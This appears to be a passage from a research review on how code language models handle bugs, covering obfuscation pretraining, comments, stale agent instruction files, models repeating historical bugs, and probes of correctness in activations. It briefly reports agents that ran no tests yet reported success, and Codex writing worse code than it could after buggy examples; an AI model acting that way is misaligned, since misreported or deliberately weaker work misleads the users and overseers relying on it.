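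Missing names can even be useful in training. *DOBF* (2021) introduced a pretraining task in which a model restores the original names in code that has had them replaced with placeholders. For example, to guess `total` for `VAR_0` when `VAR_0 = VAR_0 + VAR_1` appears inside a loop, the model has to detect that the variable accumulates a sum. The task encourages the model to use what the code does, since it can't rely on the original names.

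Paul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ObscuraCoder*, extended the idea by training models on whole pairs of original and obfuscated files, in both directions. They compared these models with others of the same size that had only ordinary pretraining, using 272 billion tokens for each. The ordinary models read their collection of source code twice. For the others, Paul and colleagues replaced more than half of that material with obfuscated code and pairs. These are the results for the largest size, 2.8 billion parameters:

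| Test | Ordinary pretraining | With obfuscated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| completing programs after semantics-preserving changes to their syntax | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| writing code that uses software libraries | 10.8% | 14.8% |
| classifying code as defective or sound | 64.7% | 65.6% |

The first two gains are large for a change that required no new documentation. Timing also mattered. When Paul and colleagues trained the ordinary model on 8 billion tokens of pairs after pretraining, its score on the first test rose by less than one point.

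The third result is more relevant to bugs, and its gain was under a point. Learning that a program can keep its meaning when its names change may make a model less dependent on names, but spotting a defect often requires knowing what the programmer intended, and blank names remove some of the evidence for that. It also isn't clear that restoring names teaches execution, since someone can recognise a running total from its typical form without working out its value at each step.

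### Missing comments and incorrect comments

When a trained model reads code, an incorrect comment seems to be worse than none. The survey *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Source Code Analysis* (2025) describes a study in which incorrect documentation significantly reduced models' understanding, while incomplete or missing documentation had little effect. Shen and colleagues' test had similar results for names, with most models managing without them but following wrong ones. *Beyond Synthetic Benchmarks* (2025) likewise found that complete docstrings gave a benefit of at most 2.7% when models wrote whole classes.

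Comments can help much more when the task depends on what the programmer intended. *On the Impact of Code Comments for Automated Bug-Fixing* (Vitale, Guglielmi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that consists of `return sorted(list)`. In Python, this puts capital letters before lower-case ones, which is correct if the programmer wanted that order but a bug if the sort was meant to ignore case. A reader can't tell which was intended from the code alone.

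Researchers fine-tuned two models to repair Java functions, with and without comments. Repair accuracy was up to three times as high when both the training and test code had comments. Models trained with comments did no worse on code without them, so keeping comments in the training data carried little risk.

However, the threefold gain is close to a best case. Fewer than 20% of the functions had any comments, so Vitale and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write new ones from the fixed version of each function. These comments could describe the repair itself, which a programmer who had made the mistake wouldn't have known to write down. The most influential comments were those about how the function works, which are also the most likely to contain such hints.

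Real comments are less reliable. *DocPrism* (Xu, Wahab and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at least 11% of code-documentation pairs across four programming languages are inconsistent. Some of those comments may correctly describe what the programmer intended, while the code is wrong. Others describe an earlier version of the program.

Outdated text also affects current coding agents. Many projects contain an instruction file that tells agents how to work on the code, and developers don't always update it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes agents that followed an old rule to store money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, even though the existing code used whole cents. It proposes fixing this with one sentence that tells the agent to follow the code when it conflicts with the file.

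Agents do better when running something exposes the problem. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents that read outdated instructions still fixed the bug in nearly every run, though with more work, and they got past the outdated step in 130 of 133 cases. But the error wasn't always visible. In 64 of 80 runs with an old test command, at least one attempt ran no tests, and the software reported it as a success.

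### Comments about purpose and comments about behaviour

The effect of a comment on learning depends on what it describes. Three true statements could accompany the faulty `sum_to`:

| Statement | What it can teach |
|---|---|
| "The caller wants the sum from 1 to n." | intended behaviour, and that this code has a bug |
| "Adds the whole numbers from 1 up to, but not including, n." | program semantics, with no sign of a bug |
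| "`range` stops before its upper limit." | a rule of Python that applies to every other program |

A model that writes comments from code alone can't reliably explain what the program should do, but it can try to describe what the code does. *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026) presents a tool that tries to describe a function accurately and completely. It succeeded for 53.4% of the functions tested. If a function has a bug, even a perfect description would document the bug as though it were intended, unless a person compared the description with what the program should do.

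*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (2026) translated faulty generated code into plain-language documentation. A reader who knew the goal could then spot a large share of the failures, such as a missing step or a wrong value. Other failures stayed hidden because they depended on details of Python, such as what an argument means or whether a function changes its input. Describing a program's purpose leaves out many of the rules that determine what it does.

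The experiments on training data don't yet separate these effects. Song and colleagues measured how well models write functions from a description, which depends heavily on connecting words with code. They didn't test whether extra comments made the models better at predicting what a function returns. A direct test would train one model on code with comments about its purpose and another on the same code with comments about its behaviour, then compare how well they predict the output of functions like `f`.

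## Surveys of real bugs and how often models repeat them

### How a fixed bug stays in the data

When a programmer fixes `sum_to`, the old version of the file stays in the project's history. Other projects may have copied the old version, and their owners may never hear about the fix. A dataset that gathers code from many projects can therefore contain the bug, the fix or both.

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, measured how often this happens in The Stack v2, a public training dataset with about 583 million distinct file versions. They looked up each version in World of Code, a research database that holds the history of nearly all public projects. 17.3% of them had a newer version, and of those, coincidentally also 17.3% had one produced by a commit that looked like a bug fix. So about 3% of the dataset, or 17 million file versions, had a known fix that the dataset's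 builders could have used. In a smaller version of the dataset without near-duplicates, the figure was about 1.5%. Half of the newer versions dated from June 2020 or earlier, years before the dataset came out in 2024.

The 3% is a rough estimate. Jahanshahi and Mockus identified fixes by words such as "fix", "bug" and "error" in the commit message, and 3 of the 20 commits they checked were not clearly fixes. A commit can also change ten files to fix a bug in one of them. On the other hand, the method misses bugs that nobody has found. About 62% of the file versions were the first version of their file, and nearly 95% of those had never changed. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that few people use this code, in which case there has been little chance to find its bugs. Some of it may have needed no changes.

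Removing near-duplicates doesn't reliably solve the problem. A fix like the one in `sum_to` changes only a few characters, so the buggy and fixed versions are near-duplicates, and a filter that keeps one of them doesn't check which is correct.

### Completing lines that people got wrong

In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) tested whether old bugs in the training data affect what models write. They used ManySStuBs4J, a collection of Java bugs from 1,000 popular projects. Each bug is in a single statement and is easy to fix once found. They removed duplicates and cases where the programmer had changed something else at the same time, which left 16,899 pairs of a bug and its fix. A model received the code before the faulty statement and had to continue it. This code was the same for the buggy and fixed versions, so it favored neither.

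The best-known model in the test was Codex, which OpenAI trained on public GitHub code and which powered the coding assistant Copilot. Its largest version wrote the historical bug 4,452 times, the fix 2,267 times and something else 10,180 times, a ratio of 1.96 bugs to each fix. For the eight other models and sizes, the ratio was between 1.3 and 2.1. It fell with size in all three model families, though only from 2.06 to 1.96 in Codex.

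Outdated files alone don't easily explain this. Programmers had fixed all of these bugs by February 2019, and OpenAI collected the training data for Codex in 2020 or later. By then, the current versions of these projects should have contained the fixes.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, ran a similar test with 546 bugs from Defects4J, a standard collection of faults in open-source Java projects. In one of them, a programmer needed to go through two shapes, `p1` and `p2`, and wrote:

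```java
iterator1 = p1.getPathIterator(null);
iterator2 = p1.getPathIterator(null);
```

The second line should use `p2`. When GPT-3.5 had to complete this code, it made the same mistake.

Guo and colleagues tested seven models. Each model supplied only one line of a larger program, so they couldn't run its output and instead compared the line's text with the bug and the fix. On average, 151 lines were identical or closer to the fix, 149 were identical or closer to the bug, and the other 246 resembled neither. A line close to the fix can still be wrong, since one wrong character can be a bug, but volunteers who checked 300 cases agreed with the classification in 84% of them.

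The paper reports that 44% of the models' errors were identical to the historical bug, though the counts in its results table give 40% (415 of 1,043). The same table shows that 47% of correct completions (495 of 1,054) were identical to the historical fix, so models repeated fixes word for word at least as often as bugs. These exact matches are not strong evidence of memorisation, because a short line may have only two or three plausible versions, and a model can match one of them without having seen it before.

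GPT-4o shows clearer signs of memorization. On Defects4J, 83% of its errors were identical to the historical bug, compared with 21% on ConDefects, a collection of faults from October 2021 to September 2023 that models are less likely to have been trained on. But the share of its correct-side completions that matched the fix exactly also fell, from 85% to 39%, so lines in ConDefects may just be harder to guess word for word.

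Guo and colleagues also tested whether averaging would remove the errors. They varied the temperature from 0.1 to 1.6 and, in a separate test, chose the completion most similar to those of the other models, but neither helped much. Of the completions chosen by this voting that resembled either the correct or the buggy version, 51% resembled the correct one. The bug seems to have been the most likely completion for these lines about half the time, so voting often selected it. The balance was nearly the same for DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, with 192 completions resembling the correct version and 178 resembling the buggy one.

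### Whether the model had seen the bug

A model could repeat a bug because it memorized that line, or because it tends to make the same mistakes as programmers. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, distinguished these explanations by checking whether each version of the 16,899 statements was in the training data. They used Mellum-4B, SmolLM3 and three sizes of StarCoder2, all trained partly on code from The Stack v2.

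Searching 68 terabytes of code for every statement would be slow, so Al-Kaswan and colleagues used Data Portraits, a 90-gigabyte index of the dataset. The index ignores spaces and line breaks, splits each file into consecutive 50-character blocks and stores a short fingerprint of each block. Any 99-character passage from a file must contain at least one whole block. The researchers therefore extended each shorter statement with surrounding code until it had 99 characters, then checked whether the index contained any 50-character stretch of it.

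False matches between fingerprints are rare, about 1 in 1,000. Partial matches are a bigger problem, because a matching block may cover only about half of the statement. If that half is the same in the bug and the fix, the index shows both as present even when the dataset contains only one. Some pairs in the "both" group below may therefore belong in another group.

The last three columns show how often StarCoder2-7B rated the fix above the bug on three measures:

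| In the training data | Pairs | Share of pairs | Lowest token probability | Perplexity | Average token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 11,286 | 67% | 76% | 57% | 54% |
| both | 2,169 | 13% | 73% | 51% | 49% |
| only the bug | 1,109 | 7% | 78% | 44% | 38% |
| only the fix | 2,335 | 14% | 68% | 62% | 60% |

When the data contained only one version, that version was the fix about twice as often as the bug. Yet when the models generated five completions for each statement, they reproduced the bug substantially more often than the fix in all four groups. The gap was widest when the data contained only the bug. Having only the fix in the data helped StarCoder2 a little and SmolLM3 hardly at all.

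Models repeated the bugs least often when they had seen neither version, but they still repeated them more often than they wrote the fixes. A model therefore doesn't need to have seen a particular mistake to make it. It may have learned the mistake from similar code elsewhere, or it may be following a general habit that is wrong on this line. In the `p1` and `p2` example, a model that copies the previous line with as few changes as possible will produce the bug without any memory of the original file.

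Memorization probably contributes to this, but the groups differ in other ways too. When only the buggy version was in the data, the bug had survived an average of 14,152 commits before somebody fixed it, compared with 4,735 when neither version was. Bugs that last that long may resemble correct code, which could lead reviewers to miss them and models to repeat them. Jesse and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Codex, where the bugs it repeated had taken a median of 265 commits to fix, compared with 106 for those it did not repeat.

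The effect of exposure also depended on the kind of bug. All the models preferred the fix when it changed an operator, such as `<` to `<=`, whichever version they had seen. When the fix changed a number, they tended to prefer the version in their training data. By one measure based on all the tokens, Mellum-4B preferred the correct number in 87 of 118 pairs when it had seen only the fix, and in 56 of 158 when it had seen only the bug. This makes sense, because the surrounding code often shows which comparison a loop needs but rarely shows whether a timeout should be 30 or 60 seconds, so a model has little to go on except what it has seen.

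### Why scoring and sampling disagree

The fix scored better than the bug on the lowest-token measure in 68% to 79% of pairs, yet the models wrote the bug more often. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that a model has in some sense learned that the fix should be more probable, but that sampling can still produce the bug. A simpler explanation is that the lowest token probability is a poor guide to what a model will write.

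To write a line, a model has to produce every token in it, so the chance of getting the whole line is the product of all the token probabilities. The lowest one is only one factor in that product. Suppose the bug and the fix differ in their last three tokens:

| Version | First token | Second token | Third token | Lowest probability | Chance of all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| bug | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 13.5% |
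| fix | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 7.5% |

The lowest-token measure ranks the fix above the bug, but sampling at a temperature of 1 produces the bug nearly twice as often as the fix. The sampling followed the model's probabilities exactly, so this is not a sampling error.

Perplexity is closer to what sampling does because it counts every token. It is still slightly lower for the fix when neither version was in the data, partly because it averages over the length of a line. If a 10-token bug has a probability of 0.80 per token and a 14-token fix has 0.81, the fix has the lower perplexity, but the model will write it in full only 5% of the time, compared with 11% for the bug. Fixes in this collection tend to be longer because they often add a condition or an argument.

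The two tests also weight lines differently. Scoring counts every pair once, while sampling counts only lines predictable enough for a model to reproduce word for word. Those may be the lines where the usual way of writing something is the bug.

The lowest-token measure also favoured the fix more when the model had seen only the bug than when it had seen only the fix, which is hard to explain as either memory or knowledge. Length may be part of the reason, since a longer line has more chances to contain an unlikely token, and the fix was more often the longer version in the fix-only group. The two versions also tie if their least likely token comes before the point where they differ, and the published counts suggest that the comparison left out such pairs. For Mellum-4B and bugs in numbers, the bug-only group has 158 pairs by the measure that uses all the tokens and only 21 by the lowest-token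 measure.

Still, a modest preference for fixes fits older research. Ray and co-authors reported in 2016 that buggy lines were, on average, less predictable to simple statistical models of code than other lines, and that fixing them made them more predictable. Jesse and colleagues found that Codex assigned bugs and their fixes about equal probability. But they compared only lines that Codex had generated, which mostly excluded bugs it would have rated improbable. Unusual code is at best a weak sign of a bug, and a bug that many programmers make won't look unusual.

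### Why these numbers are not general error rates

The test sets in these studies contain only lines where a person made a mistake, reviewers missed it and somebody later found it. Jesse and colleagues cite a rate of only one simple bug of this kind per 1,600 lines. The studies therefore don't show that models write more bugs than correct code.

A made-up example shows how much testing a model only on lines that programmers got wrong can raise its error rate. Suppose that programmers write 1.6 million lines, of which 1,000 are traps that they get wrong 60% of the time. They get the other lines wrong 0.025% of the time. That gives 600 bugs from traps and about 400 from ordinary lines. A model that makes mistakes exactly as often as programmers do on each kind of line would have an error rate of about 0.06% on all 1.6 million lines. On a test set made from the 1,000 known bugs, it would get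 about 360 lines wrong, or 36%, because 600 of those lines are traps.

As a partial check, Guo and colleagues also had the models complete lines with no recorded bug from the same projects, matched by type of statement. GPT-4 reproduced the correct line exactly 30% of the time, compared with 12% for lines with a history of bugs. The figures for GPT-4o were 34% and 28%. Lines that people got wrong are evidently harder for models too. But these figures don't give an error rate for ordinary code, because a line that differs from the original may work just as well.

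The same selection hides any benefit of using Codex. The sample includes only lines that a programmer got wrong, and Codex wrote the fix for 13% of them. A programmer who had accepted its suggestions there would have avoided those bugs.

Other bugs never reach these collections because programmers fix them before anyone else sees them or because nobody discovers them. Guo and colleagues excluded fixes that only added or deleted code, so their collection contains few bugs caused by forgotten checks. Models also make errors that have no historical counterpart, which a test for old human mistakes can't detect. In their review of bugs in AI-generated code, Gao and colleagues attribute a substantial share to hallucination, in which a model invents something plausible, such as an object that doesn't exist.

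### Mistakes earlier in the prompt

In the studies described so far, the models continued code that was mostly correct. When the code already contains mistakes, a model may continue it as a careless author would and make more mistakes.

OpenAI's report on Codex, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), describes a test in which the prompt included examples with subtle bugs. Codex then wrote buggy code more often than it did after good examples, even when the prompt asked for correct code. The bugs were common ones, such as off-by-one errors and single-character typos, which Codex had seen often in training, so the report argues that they had not simply confused the model. It calls the behaviour misalignment because Codex could write better code, as it did after better examples, but didn't do so when the user wanted it.

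*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, reports that larger models wrote more correct code overall, including after buggy examples, but that the gap between their results with clean and buggy examples was wider. A better predictor is presumably better at detecting how careful the author is and continuing in the same way.

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, found a much larger effect that seems to have a different cause. They took correct solutions to HumanEval problems, replaced one operator near the start with its opposite and had models write the rest. In a second test, the faulty beginnings came from programmers' rejected contest submissions. These are the percentages of programs by CodeGen-2B that passed their tests:

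| Start of the program | HumanEval, planted bug | Contest problems, real bug |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 54.9 | 37.8 |
| faulty | 3.1 | 4.3 |
| none, only the description | 9.3 | 8.6 |

The model did worse when given the start of a program containing a bug than when given no code. One problem is to determine whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. The planted bug subtracts each deposit instead of adding it, so the running total has the wrong sign. A model can still solve the problem by checking whether that total rises above zero, but it must first detect the reversed sign.

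When Dinh and colleagues read through CodeGen-2B's failures, they found that in 90% of cases it had continued as though the altered operator were still correct. The model wrote an ending that would have been right for the original code, which is nearly the opposite of imitating a careless author. The scores are so close to zero because Dinh and colleagues kept only changes that made the original ending fail, so a model that overlooks the bug is almost certain to fail too.

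They then had a second model rewrite the most suspicious line before the first model continued. This was the line containing the token whose probability fell furthest below that of the first model's top choice. The pass rate rose from 3.1% to 24.9% for planted bugs, but only from 4.3% to 7.2% for real ones. Programmers' real mistakes tend to look less out of place than randomly flipped operators.

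*Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) gives a later example with GPT-4o. The model had to adapt code to a new program, where the operator `+` no longer suited the way status values were combined. GPT-4o kept the `+` and gave it a probability of 100%. It filled in the right operator when the original was replaced with a blank. It also corrected the code when the operator was `-`, which looked wrong even without the rest of the program. GPT-4o could therefore work out the correct operator, but seeing a plausible mistake in the code stopped it from doing so.

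Context can also push a model towards the fix. Jesse and colleagues used another model to write a comment about the missing statement and placed it in the prompt. When they generated the comment from the correct version, Codex wrote more than twice as many fixes, and its ratio of bugs to fixes fell from 1.96 to 1.03. The number of bugs also rose by 20%, because the comment made it easier to guess what the statement was about. The comment contained part of the answer, so this result overstates the effect of an ordinary comment. But even comments generated from the buggy version lowered the ratio to 1.56. Jesse and colleagues suggest that the presence of a comment leads Codex to continue in the style of well-documented code, which would be the same tendency that makes it write worse code after buggy examples.

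## Whether models can tell faulty code from correct code

When shown buggy examples, Codex wrote worse code than it was able to write, and some models gave slightly higher token probabilities to fixes than to the bugs they produced. A model might therefore detect that a program is wrong and write it anyway. Researchers investigate this by looking for signs of correctness in a model's activations and comparing them with the program's test results.

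### An error detector that flags nearly everything

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained separately from a model to convert the model's activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then rebuild the activations from that list. Each number measures one feature, a direction in the activations that ideally corresponds to a single concept. In 2024, Anthropic used this method on its model Claude 3 Sonnet and found a feature that responded to errors in code.

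In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model that had only been pretrained. They gave the model Python problems from MBPP, each with a description and three tests, and recorded its activations at the last token of the prompt. They looked for the features that differed most between problems the model went on to solve and those it failed.

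The best error feature, which Tahimic and Cheng call reliable, had an F1 score of 0.821, slightly below the 0.824 that a detector would score by flagging every answer. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged answers that are really wrong, with recall, the share of wrong answers that are flagged. The feature had a precision of 0.703 and a recall of 0.985. Gemma solved only 29.9% of the problems, so flagging every answer would give a precision of 0.701 and a recall of 1. The published figures imply that the feature flagged about 98% of the wrong answers and nearly the same share of the right ones.

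A better measure here is the AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5, and this feature scored about 0.6, so it carried only a little information.

Tahimic and Cheng also tested the features in a version of Gemma fine-tuned to follow requests (instruction tuning). The error feature's F1 there was 0.772, but the model solved 38.4% of the problems, so flagging every solution as wrong would have scored 0.762. It is therefore hard to tell from this result whether the feature still detected errors after the tuning.

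The steering results are better evidence that something survived tuning. Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it writes. Tahimic and Cheng used a second feature, which was active more often before right answers than before wrong ones. Adding it repaired 4.04% of the wrong programs. Adding it at the same strength in the tuned model repaired 2.93% of the wrong programs there. In one of the repairs to the model before tuning, a function meant to count the characters in a text had returned zero for each character, and the steered model wrote a working count.

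Steering also broke 14.66% of the correct programs. At Gemma's pass rate, 1,000 problems would produce 701 wrong answers and 299 right ones. Steering would repair 28 of the wrong answers and break 44 of the right ones. Tahimic and Cheng suggest steering only when the detector predicts an error, but a detector that flags almost every answer would prevent little of this damage.

It isn't clear that this direction represents correctness. It mostly raised the probability of spaces, tabs and comments. When Tahimic and Cheng altered the model's weights to stop it using the direction, 83.6% of the previously correct programs stopped working, compared with 19.0% when they did the same with an unrelated feature. The model often wrote only comments, or nothing. It may simply need the direction to write code.

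### Predicting failure before there is any code

The activations in that study came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so the error feature could not have been responding to a fault in the program. It may have been responding to the difficulty of the problem.

A stronger result of this kind has the same ambiguity. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), Di Cicco had Qwen3-4B attempt 444 LiveCodeBench problems once each. A linear probe on the activations at the prompt's last token predicted, with an AUC of 0.881, which attempts would pass. Harder problems might have longer descriptions, so Di Cicco removed the part of the activations that varied linearly with prompt length. The AUC was still 0.842, compared with 0.657 for a prediction from length alone.

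Length is only one sign of difficulty, though. The problems ranged from easy to hard, and a description can reveal a problem's difficulty through its topic or the size of the inputs it allows. With only one attempt per problem, no analysis can separate signs that a problem is hard from signs that the program is wrong.

A probe can achieve a high AUC using only differences in difficulty between problems. Suppose a model writes ten answers to each of two problems, and nine are right for the easy problem but only one for the hard problem. A probe whose only input is the problem must give all ten answers to that problem the same score. There are 100 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. If the probe scores the easy problem higher, it ranks 81 of these pairs correctly, ties on 18 and ranks 1 incorrectly. Counting ties as half, its AUC is 0.90. For either problem alone, its AUC is 0.5.

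Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, found almost exactly this pattern in a real model. They collected up to ten answers per problem from two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, in Python, C++ and Java. They then trained probes on activations from different points in the process and computed the AUC twice, once over all answers and once only between answers to the same problem:

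| Model and what it had read | All answers | Same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, problem only | 0.891 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3-Coder, problem and its own code | 0.895 | 0.620 |
| gpt-oss, problem only | 0.720 | 0.524 |
| gpt-oss, problem and its own code | 0.864 | 0.781 |

For Qwen3-Coder, reading the finished program added almost nothing to the overall score. Nearly all of that score came from knowing which problems the model tends to fail, and the same could be true in any study that reports only the overall score.

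The result in the last row is more encouraging. Given a right and a wrong program for the same problem, the gpt-oss probe ranked them correctly 78% of the time, which problem difficulty can't explain. But when Campos and colleagues trained the probe on one programming language and tested it on another, the figure dropped to 62.3%. A loop that stops one number too early is the same mistake in Python and Java, so a general representation of faulty logic ought to transfer better. The probe may have relied partly on language-specific features of failed programs.

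### Choosing the correct program out of four

Comparing programs written for the same task also rules out task difficulty as an explanation. In *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues (2025) tested four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a direction from the differences between its activations for correct and incorrect programs. They then showed the model one correct program and three incorrect ones for each of a separate set of tasks. The program whose activations lay furthest along the direction was the correct one in 50% to 56% of tasks from BigCodeBench, a collection of practical Python problems, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

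Choosing the program with the highest average token probability scored only 5% to 6%, so far below chance that it suggests a flaw in the comparison. The correct program was always the benchmark's reference solution, while language models had written the three wrong ones. Models assign high probability to code written by other models, so the most probable program was nearly always a wrong one. The internal direction may have relied on the same difference, detecting which program was the reference solution rather than which was correct.

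Authorship probably isn't the full explanation. A second test used the direction to choose among several programs sampled from a language model. On BigCodeBench, this raised the success rate by 51.1% relative to the model's direct answers. Choosing at random raised it by 32.5%, so the direction accounted for less than half of the gain.

Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tried to remove such differences. They made small edits to reference solutions, such as changing `a + b` to `a - b` or deleting a statement, and kept only edited programs that failed their tests. Each correct program now had a faulty twin with the same style and the same variable names. In another version, they added rewritten copies of the faulty programs, with different wording but the same failure, so that a direction could not rely on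 surface details. They computed directions from these pairs and tested them on new pairs and on the original choice among four programs. These are the average accuracies, in percent:

| Examples used to find the direction | BigCodeBench, new pairs | BigCodeBench, one of four | HumanEval, new pairs | HumanEval, one of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| reference solutions and models' failed attempts | not tested | 56.7 | not tested | 52.8 |
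| reference solutions and edited copies | 83.3 | 19.6 | 71.6 | 47.6 |
| the same, with rewritten copies added | 81.7 | 19.0 | 71.1 | 48.5 |

On BigCodeBench, the direction was good at separating a program from its damaged copy but worse than guessing at finding the correct program among independent attempts. This was partly because it was read from an unsuitable layer of the network. Using examples from the benchmark to choose the layer raised the score from 19.6% to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%.

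The direction may respond to signs of damage more than to wrong behaviour. Some of the edits replaced a condition with `True` or a returned value with `None`, which can look odd whatever the task, while a model's failed attempt is usually tidy code that does the wrong thing. Dinh and colleagues' results were similar, since finding the most suspicious line helped much more with planted bugs than with programmers' real ones.

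The best evidence that models represent correctness internally comes from HumanEval. The direction was derived from pairs in which both programs came from the same solution, so it could not have been fitted to the difference between human and model code, yet it identified the correct program 47.6% of the time. But HumanEval's solutions have been public since 2021. If the models were trained on them, both the edited copies and the models' failed attempts would differ from familiar text, and that familiarity could account for part of the result.

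Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues also varied the prompt, the layer, the position in the text and the method of computing the direction. With the best combination, accuracy on BigCodeBench was 71% to 77% across the four models. When the directions came from artificial tasks, accuracy averaged 22%, slightly below chance. They conclude that the direction is not a single property of a model, because it depends so much on the examples and method used to find it.

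### Buggy and patched Java functions

Real bugs and their fixes make natural pairs because the two versions usually differ only slightly. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?* (Melo, Mamede and colleagues, 2025) used such pairs to train simple classifiers on sparse-autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B. In one example, a function built a database address and added a slash at the end even when no database name followed. The patch moved the slash inside the check for a name.

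The best F1 scores were 0.89 on a collection of 90 recent bugs, 0.76 on 488 bugs from Defects4J and 0.67 on 162 bugs that researchers had planted in HumanEval problems. Half the functions in each set were buggy, so flagging every function as buggy would score 0.67, the same as the best result on HumanEval. The 0.89 comes from a test set of only about 36 functions. The Defects4J result is therefore the most informative, and its 0.76 is a moderate improvement on 0.67.

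These classifiers could also have learned what patches look like. Many fixes add a check, for example, so a function with more checks is more likely to be the fixed version. Melo and colleagues warn that their features may reflect superficial patterns, and cite work in which sparse autoencoders found equally interpretable features in untrained networks with random weights.

### Steering towards safer code

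When the fault is narrow, steering can work much better than it did in Gemma. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao (2026) studied five security weaknesses in Python code written by Llama-3.1-8B. They computed a safety direction for each weakness from pairs of safe and vulnerable answers, and a correctness direction from safe programs that worked and safe programs that didn't. They then added both directions while the model wrote.

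To decide where to add them, the researchers switched off attention heads one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the safe answer changed. They also trained a probe on each head. Among the 256 heads with the most accurate probes, a head's rank had almost no relation to its effect on that preference. A probe can therefore find information about safety in parts of the model that contribute little to its output.

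These are the shares of answers that a static analyser flagged and that GPT-4.1 judged correct, in percent:

| Weakness | Flagged before | Flagged after | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe loading of saved data | 64.7 | 0.0 | 58.8 | 94.1 |
| unfiltered user text in web pages | 54.9 | 3.9 | 90.2 | 82.3 |
| running user text as code | 51.0 | 37.2 | 25.5 | 27.5 |
| access to files outside a permitted folder | 32.9 | 30.0 | 72.9 | 61.4 |
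| faulty checks of security certificates | 5.9 | 7.8 | 41.2 | 60.8 |

The first row is striking, but the table is close to a best case. Each weakness had only 51 to 70 test questions, and Yan and Yao used those same questions to choose the steering strength and the number of heads. When they chose these settings on separate examples, steering still improved the combined score for safety and correctness on four of the five weaknesses, all except access to forbidden files.

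Steering tended to work best when the training pairs shared one kind of repair. Code that loads saved data unsafely nearly always needs the same change, replacing a dangerous function with a safe one. A steering direction can favour the safe function without representing danger in general. The faulty `sum_to` is harder to fix this way, because a direction that always pushed the model towards `n + 1` would break functions in which `range(1, n)` is right.

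### Asking the model for a verdict

A user can't normally see a model's activations and has to rely on its answer. Campos and colleagues asked both of their models whether each program they had written was correct, and allowed only "yes" or "no". The accuracy below is the average of two rates, for accepting right programs and for rejecting wrong ones, so guessing would score 50%:

| Model and benchmark | Programs that passed their tests | Programs the model accepted | Accuracy |
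|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 55.3% | 58.3% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder, BigCodeBench | 40.2% | 71.7% | 58.3% |
| gpt-oss, LiveCodeBench | 80.4% | 44.6% | 62.8% |
| gpt-oss, BigCodeBench | 45.8% | 42.6% | 61.7% |

The models received a task description stating what each program was meant to do. Even so, Qwen3-Coder accepted far too many of its programs on BigCodeBench, while gpt-oss rejected many of its correct ones on LiveCodeBench. Having to answer with a single word is a harsh test for gpt-oss, which normally reasons before it answers. On a sample of 498 programs, letting it write about 1,100 tokens of reasoning raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 67.8%.

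In some cases, a model's activations contained information that its answer did not. On LiveCodeBench, a probe of gpt-oss's activations predicted whether the model's verdict was right with an AUC of 0.829, compared with 0.569 for the model's own confidence in the verdict. This advantage disappeared on BigCodeBench, where a probe trained on LiveCodeBench scored 0.478.

Campos and colleagues also located the part of the activations that determines the verdict, using interchange interventions like those that traced variable values in small models. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the activations along six directions between two programs produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time. But when the programming language changed, a probe on those directions predicted whether the verdict was right barely better than chance. In Qwen3-Coder, the equivalent directions remained informative.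 The activity that determines a model's verdict can therefore be separate from the information about whether that verdict is right.

Even knowing that a program has failed may not help a small model fix it. Di Cicco gave Qwen3-4B its own failed programs, along with the error output and up to four more attempts. The model repaired 20 of the 266 programs, 14 of them on the first retry.

### Agents that can run the code

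Coding agents can judge a program by running its tests as well as by reading it. In *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026) recorded 22,714 attempts by two open models to complete 1,231 tasks in real software projects. At each stage, they used probes to predict whether the current version of the code would pass the task's tests. The best AUC was 0.83 for Qwen3.6-35B and 0.73 for Laguna-XS.2. No task appeared in both the training and test data.

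This setting is more realistic than a single short function, but it adds another possible source for the signal. The agents had often just run tests and read the results, so the activations could contain those results without any independent judgement of the code. Difficulty could also explain the signal here, since an agent's code fails at every step of a task that is too hard for it.

The same problem affects the most surprising result, which is that probes could predict the outcome of an agent's edits better than chance up to about 25 steps in advance. Silva and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model represents programs it has not yet written. But a probe that detected a hard task could also predict that the code would still be failing 25 steps later. Comparing successful and failed attempts at the same task, as Campos and colleagues did for short programs, would help to separate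 the two explanations.

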